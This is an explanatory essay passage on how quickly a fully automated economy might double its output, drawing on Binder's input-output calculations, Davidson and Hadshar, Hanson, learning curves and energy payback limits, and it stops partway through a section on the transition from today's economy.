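Employers pay the $30 an hour while workers are scarce. As robots multiply, each additional one has fewer machines and less factory space to work with, so it adds less to output and earns less. In the Cobb-Douglas economy described earlier, increasing the workforce tenfold while other capital stays fixed cuts the wage by 55% and raises the robot's payback time from 6 weeks to 13. If robots are harder to substitute for other capital, with an elasticity of one half, the wage falls by 94% and payback takes about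 two years. Owners would switch to building factories well before that. In steady growth, robots and factories have to earn similar returns, so the cost of factories also limits how fast the economy can grow.

A machine's price also leaves out most of the cost of expanding its supply quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and owned buildings and equipment worth about $100 billion. Because the buildings and equipment last for years, each year's chips have to cover only part of their cost. To double its output within a year, TSMC would need about $100 billion more of them. If that year's customers had to pay for the whole expansion on top of the usual $70 billion, prices would rise to about 2.4 times their normal level.

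Shulman argues that buyers could afford this, and his figures support him. Even if the whole price of an H100 rose by that factor, to about $73,000, a chip that did $100-an-hour work would pay for itself in a month. High profits would therefore attract the money to build new factories very quickly, even wastefully. But money alone would not be enough. At 2022 prices, TSMC's factories take about 17 months to produce chips worth as much as the factories, even if materials, electricity and staff cost nothing. Matching the cost of replacing the factories would probably take longer, because company accounts normally value equipment after deducting wear.

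A chip can therefore pay for itself in under two weeks, while the factory that made it takes more than a year to do so. The factory needs steel, concrete, power and lithography machines, which print the circuits, and the industries that supply these need factories and equipment of their own. The doubling time of the whole economy depends on how quickly all of these can expand together.

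## How fast could a fully automated economy copy itself with today's methods?

Working out how fast robot makers and all their suppliers could grow together requires knowing what every industry buys from every other and how much equipment each one holds. Governments publish most of this information. *The AI industrial explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American figures to calculate that a fully automated economy could double in nine months to 1.2 years with present methods, if it reinvested everything it could.

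### What the tables record

An input-output table is a grid with a row for each product and a column for each industry. Each column lists what an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of output. For example, the column for aluminium smelting lists how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminium, and the column for aircraft lists how much aluminium goes into each dollar of aircraft.

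The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for another war.

The recipes cover only what production uses up. A smelter also needs furnaces and buildings, which last for years, and companion tables record how much of this capital each industry holds. Both sets of figures are needed to calculate how fast the whole system could expand. The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in a paper published in English in 1945. He assumed that all output beyond what production used up went into expanding production. Workers in his model were available in any number, and their food and clothing counted as inputs like coal or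 iron. These assumptions fit robots well, though they were a strange way to describe human workers.

### A two-industry example

If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, each industry's output has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

Suppose an economy has only two industries, one making materials and the other making equipment. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year, and the recipes are as follows.

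| | For each $1 of materials a year | For each $1 of equipment a year |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Equipment that must be in place | $1.50 | $0.50 |

If the equipment makers produce $100 of equipment a year, they use up $40 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce $50 to have $40 left to sell. The materials industry needs $75 of equipment and the equipment makers need $50, which makes $125 in all. Of the $100 of new equipment, $12.50 replaces what has worn out and $87.50 adds to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 87.5 / 125 = 0.7 a year. Both industries can expand at this rate indefinitely, and the economy doubles in about a year.

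The growth rate is highest when the materials industry has $75 of the equipment and the equipment makers have $50. If the split were $100 to $25, unsold materials would pile up, the economy would make $50 of equipment a year, and the growth rate would be 0.3. If the materials industry had $45, the equipment makers would run short of materials and the rate would be 0.38.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance takes the form

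x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of all industries' outputs. The grids A, D and B give, per dollar of output, the inputs used up, the capital that wears out each year and the capital that must be in place. Solving for the growth rate g and the mix of outputs x is an eigenvalue problem. The solution is a mix that the economy can keep in the same proportions while growing at rate g, the eigenvalue. By a standard theorem, only one growth rate goes with a mix in which every industry's output is positive, and this is the maximum growth rate.

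### American industry with the workers replaced

The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017 and track 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 for which they list both the industry and its main product. He takes his capital figures from official accounts that distinguish about 60 kinds of asset, such as metalworking machinery, trucks and warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year and structures lose 2 to 4%. The private business accounts leave out public roads, water systems and power stations, which factories need to run. Adding these raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

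Binder then replaces the workers by adding two industries. One makes robot bodies. Its recipe is a blend of those of existing industries (40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment), and its factories resemble car factories. The other runs data centres and sells computing to every other industry, and chips make up about half of its capital. Every industry buys computing to replace all its workers, and also buys robot bodies to replace those who do physical work.

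Robot and server prices are the same as in the payback calculations, with a robot body costing $30,000 and a server replacing about 130 people. For each dollar of yearly wages for physical work, an industry must own about 10 cents' worth of robots. For each dollar of wages of any kind, it spends about 1.5 cents a year on computing. Labour becomes so cheap that the economy grows only slightly slower than it would if robots and AI were free.

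### How long the machines run

Much industrial equipment is idle for most of the week. Binder uses official figures of about 40 working hours a week in construction and 46 in mining, compared with the equivalent of 140 in power and water utilities. Longer hours produce more from the same capital, although each dollar of output still uses the same amount of materials. In the two-industry example, running the equipment twice as long raises the growth rate from 0.7 to 1.5. The rate more than doubles because output doubles while the share of equipment that wears out each year stays at a tenth.

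Binder calculates growth at four levels of utilisation. "Current" is how plants operate now. "Full production" keeps the present shifts but leaves no machine idle during them. "Emergency" has plants staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The fourth level, 168 hours a week, is a theoretical limit at which machines never stop. The second part of the series calls the emergency level "24/7", although only the staffing is continuous. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the emergency level and the limit, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but could not eliminate it.

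Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. If wear rose in step with output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week. Using official depreciation has the opposite effect and makes the estimated growth rate too low, because it includes the value equipment loses when better equipment becomes available, which would not happen if technology stood still.

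### The results

The table shows how Binder's maximum growth rate falls as he adds costs. The rates compound continuously, so at 0.59 a year output is 80% larger after a year, and at 0.95 it is 159% larger.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI are free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
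| Costlier mining and fuel added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all these costs | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The third row doubles the capital needed to extract minerals, oil and gas. Binder means this to cover both poorer ores and a switch to cleaner energy, but it looks too small to cover the energy switch. When he replaces fossil fuels with nuclear power or with solar panels and batteries, the emergency rate drops from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50, before accounting for lags. The fourth row assumes an average lag of one month before new equipment is useful and six months before new structures are. All the rates assume that people consume nothing. Binder's illustrative allowance for consumption lowers the final emergency rate from 0.59 to 0.32.

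Even if plants ran for the same hours as they do now, instead of around the clock, the economy would still double in about a year and a half.

An economy growing at its maximum rate would also produce a very different mix of goods and services from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. These shares use present prices, which would change a lot, and today's economy would need several years to make this shift. Even so, most of what has to be copied is buildings and heavy machinery, which is why the economy takes much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself.

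### If robots and computing cost ten times as much

Binder also tests what happens if a robot body costs $300,000 and replacing a person takes ten times as much computing. At emergency utilisation, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time lengthens from about 0.9 years to 1.5. With current hours, it lengthens from 1.2 years to 2.1. These figures leave out the extra mining costs and the lags.

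In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but in his own results it cuts the growth rate by more than 40% at every level of utilisation. The results do support the weaker claim that the economy would still grow far faster than any has before. The test also covers robots that do less work than expected, because a $30,000 robot that does only a tenth of the expected work has the same effect as one that costs $300,000. Machines could therefore be idle or under repair for most of the week and still allow growth of this kind, provided they could do all the jobs.

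Computing could turn out to be more than ten times as expensive. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, a hundred times Binder's main estimate, each dollar of yearly wages would require nearly $5 of data-centre capital instead of 5 cents. In a reply to a reader, posted under the username djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot. He expects falling AI costs to make this temporary. That is reasonable, but it relies on technical progress that the calculation otherwise excludes.

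### Other countries

American industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He used data on 45 broad industries and assumed that robots and AI were free. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report output that their equipment there did not produce, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The maximum growth rates of the other 16 average 0.54 a year and range from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year).

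The United States also comes out at 0.54, lower than the 0.61 that Binder gets from 398 industries. He attributes the gap to the broader categories, which average together industries that could grow at different speeds, so he expects finer data to raise the other countries' rates as well. The comparison between countries makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of American statistics, but it does not rule out a flaw in the method, because he uses much the same one for every country.

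### Hanson's 18 months

Binder points out that other estimates which assume full automation also give doubling times of around a year. One of them is much older. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), starts from a standard growth model with labour, computers and other capital. While computers are expensive, they do a few jobs and make human workers more productive. Once they are cheap enough they take over the human jobs too, and their number can grow as fast as investors want. From then on, the steady growth rate is

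g = (a + s × c) / (1 − k − s)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents k and s measure how strongly output responds to ordinary capital and to computers, including those that do human jobs. Hanson sets a at 0.01, k at 0.5 and s at 0.27, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 0.35. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.45 a year, doubling every 18 months. Before machines take over the jobs, the same assumptions give growth of 4.3% a year.

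This agrees with Binder's figure, but for different reasons. If computers stopped getting cheaper, Hanson's formula would give 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4% a year, so roughly nine tenths of the growth in his model comes from cheaper computers, a technical improvement that Binder rules out. With no technical progress at all, growth in Hanson's model would gradually stop. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, because k and s add up to only 0.77, while Binder assumes that it exactly doubles output. Binder's assumption seems better for the first few doublings, since a second identical factory should produce as much as the first if it can get the same materials.

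Hanson also ignores wear and lets new capital start work immediately, and both assumptions speed up growth. Raising his exponents by a fifth, while adjusting general technology to keep growth before the takeover about the same, cuts the doubling time to less than six months. His 18-month figure therefore does little to confirm Binder's estimate.

### Davidson and Hadshar's one year

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could at first double its stock of robots in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways, and put more trust in the one that compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, using $5.4 trillion of equipment and structures. At that rate it takes about two years to produce capital worth as much as the existing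 stock.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for several things the ratio leaves out. Building a complex factory often takes more than a year, and robots cost something to employ, though probably less than people. But automated factories could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

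The starting figure of two years is a little too long, because factories that continuously reinvested their output would double in about 1.4 years. But the ratio covers only manufacturing, and factories can't expand without mines, railways and power stations. Electricity needs especially heavy investment, about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output in Binder's data. The main advantage of an input-output table is that it includes these supplying industries. The allowance for better management is also a guess about what AI could achieve, and Binder's figures don't depend on it.

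The other method starts with a robot's payback time. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and earns back a price of $100,000 in five months. As with TSMC's chips, that price covers only a small part of the cost of expanding the factories quickly. After allowing for this and for the extra cost of building in a hurry, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot is currently human mental work that AI could do almost for free.

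Davidson and Hadshar describe the work as a rough research note, and its appendix ends with an initial doubling time of a few years instead of one. They also credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea behind the first method. Their estimate and Binder's are therefore closer to one line of reasoning worked out at two levels of detail than to two independent findings.

### Weaknesses of the method

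Binder's model assumes that each industry buys its inputs in fixed proportions, however large the economy becomes. Real firms change their methods when something gets scarce, for example by wiring buildings with aluminium when copper is expensive. Von Neumann's original problem let producers choose among several ways of making the same good. An extra choice can never lower the maximum growth rate, because producers are free to ignore it. Assuming fixed proportions is therefore more likely to make the estimated growth rate too low than too high, as long as existing methods still work on a much larger scale.

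The recipes also come from factories designed for human workers. Binder argues that this too makes his estimate conservative, because methods suited to human hands and wages suit robots poorly, and growth would be considerably faster if the methods could change. That is plausible for a mature robot economy. But the data describe plants where people clear jams, notice faults and improvise repairs, and the model assumes that the same equipment would produce just as much without them. The tables cannot confirm this assumption, because no statistics exist for an economy without workers.

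Another difficulty is that the tables are in dollars, which can hide an essential part. A special bearing or magnet may cost a few dollars and come from a single factory, but the table records it as a small purchase from a large industry. This could matter a great deal if that factory needs much more capital or time to expand than the rest of its industry does.

The capital data also don't distinguish all 398 industries. The official accounts give capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broad groups, and Binder assigns each industry the average for its group. The model therefore assumes that a chip factory needs no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry. Since the model has no foreign trade, it also treats imported parts as if American industry made them with its own mix of equipment. Binder replies that chips are too small a share of total capital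 to hold back steady growth, but he concedes that he may have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

The official accounts also value equipment after deducting wear, which probably makes the estimate too high. A ten-year-old press may count for a third of its original price while stamping almost as many parts as a new one, but a growing economy has to build new presses at full cost. If old equipment generally works nearly as well as new, the figures understate how much capital each extra dollar of output requires. In the two-industry example, needing 50% more equipment would cut the growth rate from 0.7 to 0.43 and lengthen the doubling time to 1.6 years. The size of the error depends on how quickly machines lose their usefulness as they age, which is harder to observe than how quickly they lose resale value.

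The calculation has not been peer reviewed. Binder published it as forum posts and revised it in May 2026, when more realistic assumptions about robots and computing moderately lowered the growth rates. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and data sources, with heavy help from AI. The sources are public and the method is decades old, so other researchers could check the work fairly easily.

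Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is, according to Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a forum. He is right about the likelihood, because input-output tables contain no evidence about whether anyone will achieve full automation.

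## How much faster could the doublings become with better methods and technology?

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with today's production methods, which suit an economy where workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. In a robot economy, labour would be almost free, and equipment would be so productive that tying it up for a month would be costly. In the third part of his series, Binder works out how fast the economy could grow if factories adapted to these conditions using only current or past methods. His main estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. New technology might shorten that to weeks, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

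### Four changes that need no inventions

Binder is most confident in the gains from no longer paying for things that only human workers need. The largest saving is on offices, followed by management and administrative services such as payroll. He also takes 10% off the cost of factory buildings and vehicles, which would no longer need toilets, car parks or drivers' cabs. These cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about twelve months to nine and a half.

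Running every plant more like the best ones helps less. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one. Binder assumes AI managers could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. He also counts half the improvement as saved labour, which is worth little once labour is almost free.

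Switching to cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. Suppose a solid warehouse costs $100,000 and lasts 40 years, while a flimsier one costs $80,000 and lasts 20. At an interest rate of 5%, the solid warehouse costs about $7,500 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one $8,000. If money invested elsewhere would earn 70% a year, the solid one costs $72,500 a year and the flimsy one only $60,000. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for nearly all of that time.

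Nobody knows how far designers could take this, though there are limits because foundations must still bear their loads and power lines must still carry their current. Binder asked the AI model Claude to estimate the limit for each kind of equipment, but acknowledges that no measurements support the estimates.

The remaining change is to use more labour with each machine. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8% of the present wage, so it would pay to employ far more workers and install less machinery. In his main case, half of all industries cut their equipment per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking these results too seriously, because he extrapolates from how firms respond to small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%.

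### Why 1947 methods allow faster growth

American input-output tables, which go back to 1947, imply that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Over those seventy years, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each dollar of output. Once factories can produce workers, capital becomes the limit on growth. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. At 8% of today's wages, fifty robot workers would cost as much as four people, so the old mill would be the better investment.

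A robot economy could not rely on 1947 methods alone, because nobody made robots or AI chips then. Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each with its own methods. The islands can trade 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. Each island makes everything else for itself, except robots and computers, which all come from the 2017 island. A program then searches for the combination of methods that grows fastest. That combination mostly uses the oldest methods for heavy materials and those of 1987 for machinery.

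| Changes included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No spending on human workers' needs | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| No spending on human workers' needs, and older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, and every change except extra labour | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

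Binder leaves the extra labour out of the last row because older methods already use more labour. All the rates assume that plants are staffed around the clock and that no output is consumed. The first rate is higher than the 0.59 given earlier, partly because it omits the allowance for costlier mining and partly because it assumes faster construction.

Binder's range is 1 to 2 a year, and the lower half has better support. The goods he can count in tonnes or kilowatt-hours are the most comparable. For many of the others he has to rely on inflation-adjusted sales, which are a poor guide to whether two products are alike. The 1947 capital figures are also weak. Binder had to borrow the mix of buildings and equipment from 1963. Private firms had also built little during the Depression and the war, so much of what they owned in 1947 was old. The accounts deduct wear, so they undervalue these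 old plants and probably exaggerate how quickly an economy using 1947 methods could grow.

### How construction lags limit the gain

More productive equipment shortens the doubling time by less and less, because factories take time to build. Suppose that the existing stock of machines, K, produces new machines worth a times its own value each year, and that each new machine takes L years to build and start up. The machines that start work today come from the output of L years ago, when the stock was smaller:

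growth of K at time t = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of exp(−gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

g = a × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster an economy grows, the smaller it was when it paid for the machines that are starting work now. With a lag of half a year, raising a from 1 to 10 lifts g only from about 0.70 to about 2.65. The table gives the resulting doubling times in days.

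| Value of a | No lag | One-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 273 | 360 |
| 10 | 25 | 42 | 95 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13 | 44 |

An economy that already doubles in a few months gains a lot from faster construction. When a is 10, cutting the lag from six months to one month more than halves the doubling time, which helps about as much as making the machines another ten times as productive. When a is 1, the same cut shortens the doubling time by about a quarter.

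Binder gives each industry its own lags, counting the time it takes to make something but not the time customers spend waiting in a queue. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to build, although buyers may wait years for one. He then assumes that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and speed up every physical step to the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, with robot crews working day and night. Concrete would still need time to harden, and furnace linings to cure. Eliminating permit time is as much a political decision as a technical one, so his faster growth rates depend partly on what governments allow.

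### Learning curves

Better technology could make machines easier to produce as well as more productive. Manufacturers often find that the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve or Wright's law. In Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy*, the researcher Doyne Farmer explains that Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in 1936, when the cost of making a particular aeroplane at one factory fell by about 20% with each doubling. At that rate, about three doublings of cumulative production halve the cost.

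Davidson and Hadshar apply the idea to robots. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast, so the growth rate doubles. They collect estimates of how many times production must double to halve costs. The estimates are 3 for the economy as a whole, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy and only 0.2 for computer chips, which are a famous exception. For robots, an investment firm estimates 1 but has not published its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

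Suppose the doubling time halves every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before, so the fourth takes six months and the eighteenth about a week. By then the number of robots would have grown more than 100,000-fold. To estimate how many robots the Earth could support, Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches it and that each needs 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would be enough for 10^14 robots, a billion times the number of humanoids manufactured so far, so the number could double 30 times.

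But robots also need mines, power stations and factories, which start from a much larger base. The world already uses about 18 terawatts of power, so its energy use could double only about nine times before it reached the same 5% of sunlight. If the stock of factories and power stations grew in line with energy use, producers would have far fewer doublings to learn from. The table shows the resulting doubling times for each case, starting from a doubling time of one year.

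| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | After 9 doublings | After 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 months | 6 days |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 1 | 17 hours | 0.03 seconds |

The 0.03 seconds is impossible, and it appears because learning curves describe the past and contain no physical limits. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold growth back. The nine-doubling column suggests that this is a serious problem for their argument, because at the rate of improvement typical of the whole economy, learning would bring the doubling time down to weeks but not days.

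Construction lags are a further obstacle, since a cheaper factory does not necessarily take less time to build. There is also some doubt about what causes learning curves. Production of successful technologies has usually grown at a fairly steady rate, so a cost that falls with every doubling of production also falls with every passing year. This makes it hard to tell from the data whether production experience or years of research lowered the cost. If it was mostly research, an economy that doubled every month would not get cheaper machines every month unless AI sped up the research too. According to Volts, many technologies have no learning curve at all.

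### The least energy a power system needs

Physical limits give a firmer estimate of how fast an economy could grow. A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate enough energy to build its own replacement, which it must do before it can double. If that time is one year, the growth rate of the system, and of any economy that runs on it, cannot exceed 1 a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder finds that an economy powered entirely by today's solar panels would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. Energy would then limit growth more than any other industry he examines.

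The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice this minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. Large savings therefore have to come from using less material.

Binder designs a solar panel made of thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it down. It would last one year instead of the usual 25. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and produces an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Most users also need power at night and away from the panels. Adding batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises the time to about ten days. Even if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics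 allows, it would still be more than three days.

The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. For an aluminium smelting cell, the energy that went into building it equals the energy that passes through it in about 16 days. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because the cell works for years. In an economy growing at a rate g per day, the average machine has been running for only 1/g days, so each unit of output has to carry a larger share of the energy spent on the factory. Binder adds this up over 36 processes and gets

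g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time in days if factories took no energy to build, and the 154 reflects the energy they do take. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to build factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting those delays.

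These figures depend on equipment that nobody has built. The film needs a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not produced at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Claude estimated the size of each factory and its construction time, usually two to three weeks. Still, the 32-day figure doesn't depend on the lightweight factories, so it is more believable that a power system could double within a month or two than that it would take the exact number of days given.

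The result is also only an upper limit on growth, because it covers a single industry. With today's methods, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate of Binder's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He thinks that mining and smelting could probably keep up with the faster power system, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. An advanced chip now spends about 90 days in the factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would have to set aside a huge share of its output for chips that would not be ready until it was about fifty times as large.

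### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

Smaller machines can also work faster. A robot arm half as long, whose hand moves at the same speed, finishes each movement in half the time. The arm and the parts it makes each weigh an eighth as much, so it handles its own weight in material twice as fast. If every process worked this way, an economy of machines at one fifth of normal size could copy itself five times as fast. But some processes don't, because small ovens lose heat more quickly and small electric motors are weak for their size. Small machines also have to make their parts more precisely, and they would eventually have to build larger machines if people wanted full-sized houses and ships.

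The most extreme case Davidson and Hadshar describe is a nanotechnology stage, when very small machines could build a wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, describes the same stage as atomically precise manufacturing, which means placing individual atoms or molecules where a design requires them. Davidson and Hadshar note that small objects have more surface for their weight, so they can absorb materials faster. They suggest that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

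Energy would still limit growth if the machines were smaller. According to Binder, an economy based on nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and cables, and its power system would take weeks to double. If it did all its work where the sunlight fell, energy alone would not rule out a doubling time of several days.

### What living things show

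Living things already copy themselves faster than any of these designs. The fastest cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, double every couple of hours in good conditions. A reader commenting on Davidson and Hadshar points out that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. Davidson and Hadshar prefer examples of animals with brains, because a useful machine has to respond to its surroundings and follow complicated instructions. In ideal conditions, fruit flies double in days and rats in about six weeks. These two animals are the main basis for the "days or weeks" figure.

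One objection is that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations have rarely doubled in less than 20 years, and a complete industrial economy is much larger and more complicated than a person. Shulman replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that this slowness comes partly from constraints that need not apply to machines. Animals depend on a limited supply of food, and their young have to learn what adults know, whereas a new robot can receive a copy of everything earlier robots have learned.

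The point about learning is convincing, especially for people, who spend much of their lives growing up and being taught. The point about food is weaker. Laboratory fruit flies double in days because someone else provides sugar and protein, which is a bit like supplying a factory with finished parts, whereas an economy has to make its own parts from ore and sunlight. Plants and cyanobacteria are better comparisons in this respect because they build themselves from air, water and dissolved minerals, but they are much simpler than anything that could run a factory.

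A living cell can copy itself within hours using sunlight and common materials, which means the year or so that today's industry would need is not a physical limit. But a cell makes little except more cells. It works in water, and its parts are so close together that molecules can drift from one to the next. It doesn't smelt steel or send electricity across a continent, and Binder argues for this reason that nothing like algae could power a real economy.

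Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the growth of fruit fly populations weak evidence about AI, since people can always argue for a different comparison. It adds that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be for even a vast number of AI researchers to develop nanotechnology. Evolution had billions of years to produce the cell, and the speed at which a cell divides doesn't show how long it would take to invent a machine that could do the same.

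## How long would the switch from today's economy take?

Even once machines could do all the work, today's economy could not immediately start doubling every year. It has plenty of homes, shops and offices, but it makes too few of the machines and metals that new factories need. The doubling time of about a year applies only to an economy with today's technology and equipment chosen for growth. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder distinguishes that case from growth with the equipment that exists today, and estimates that the first doubling from today's equipment would take roughly four to five years.

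### Starting with a small automated sector

Suppose investors build a separate group of fully automated mines, factories and power stations. The group reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g. The rest of the economy, whose output Y stays constant, also supplies it with a fraction s of that output each year:

growth of K = g × K + s × Y

If the automated sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

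K = (s × Y / g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Let v be the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K reaches v × Y. Solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on structures, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as roughly the most the country could divert. If s is 0.13, g is 0.6 and each dollar of output needs $3 of capital (v = 3), then gv/s is 13.8 and the first doubling takes ln(14.8) / 0.6, or 4.5 years. The table shows how this time changes with s and g.

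| Share of output supplied | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

With g at 0.6, cutting the supply s from 13% to 0.1% adds only eight years to the switch, because the automated sector soon builds far more equipment than it receives. Each tenfold cut in s adds at most ln 10 / g, which is 3.8 years at this rate. Binder's own figures for the switch are about five years at 13% and twelve at 0.1%.

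A real economy could not divert the full 13% for long. Most American investment replaces worn-out capital, so diverting all of it would leave existing homes and factories to decay. If the economy diverted 5% instead, the first doubling would take six years.

### Binder's model of 71 industries

The formula assumes that the automated sector can buy whatever it needs, but today's machine makers could not fill all the orders. Binder models the switch industry by industry, using the 2017 American tables grouped into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and where to add capacity, and no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now, and the planner can invest everything else.

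The planner's ultimate goal matters little if the planner looks far enough ahead. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would do best to build up machinery, metals and construction first, let the whole economy grow at its maximum rate, and switch to making shoes near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will go out of the way to use a motorway.

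Binder measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because every industry uses energy. The table shows how long utilities take to reach each multiple of their present output.

| Utilisation | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency (staffed around the clock) | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and basic metals double within months because they start so small. Utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. At current utilisation, their second doubling takes 1.9 years and their third 1.5, close to the 1.3 years that this version of the model gives for steady growth at the maximum rate. Making robots and computing free would only shorten the first doubling from 4.3 years to 4.1.

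The planner could also tear down buildings and reuse their parts, but Binder finds that this would save a few months at most, even with unrealistically high recovery of materials. The United States has about $50 trillion of structures and equipment, much of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. People are using most of this, and houses are of little use for making factories.

### How lags and saving stretch the first doubling

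These times assume that new equipment starts work immediately. With Binder's construction lags, which average 0.3 to 0.5 years, the first doubling of utilities at emergency utilisation takes about four years instead of 2.4.

People would also want to consume some of the extra output. Binder models this by capping the share of output that is invested, while never letting consumption fall below its present level. The table gives the time to the first doubling of utilities, again at emergency utilisation.

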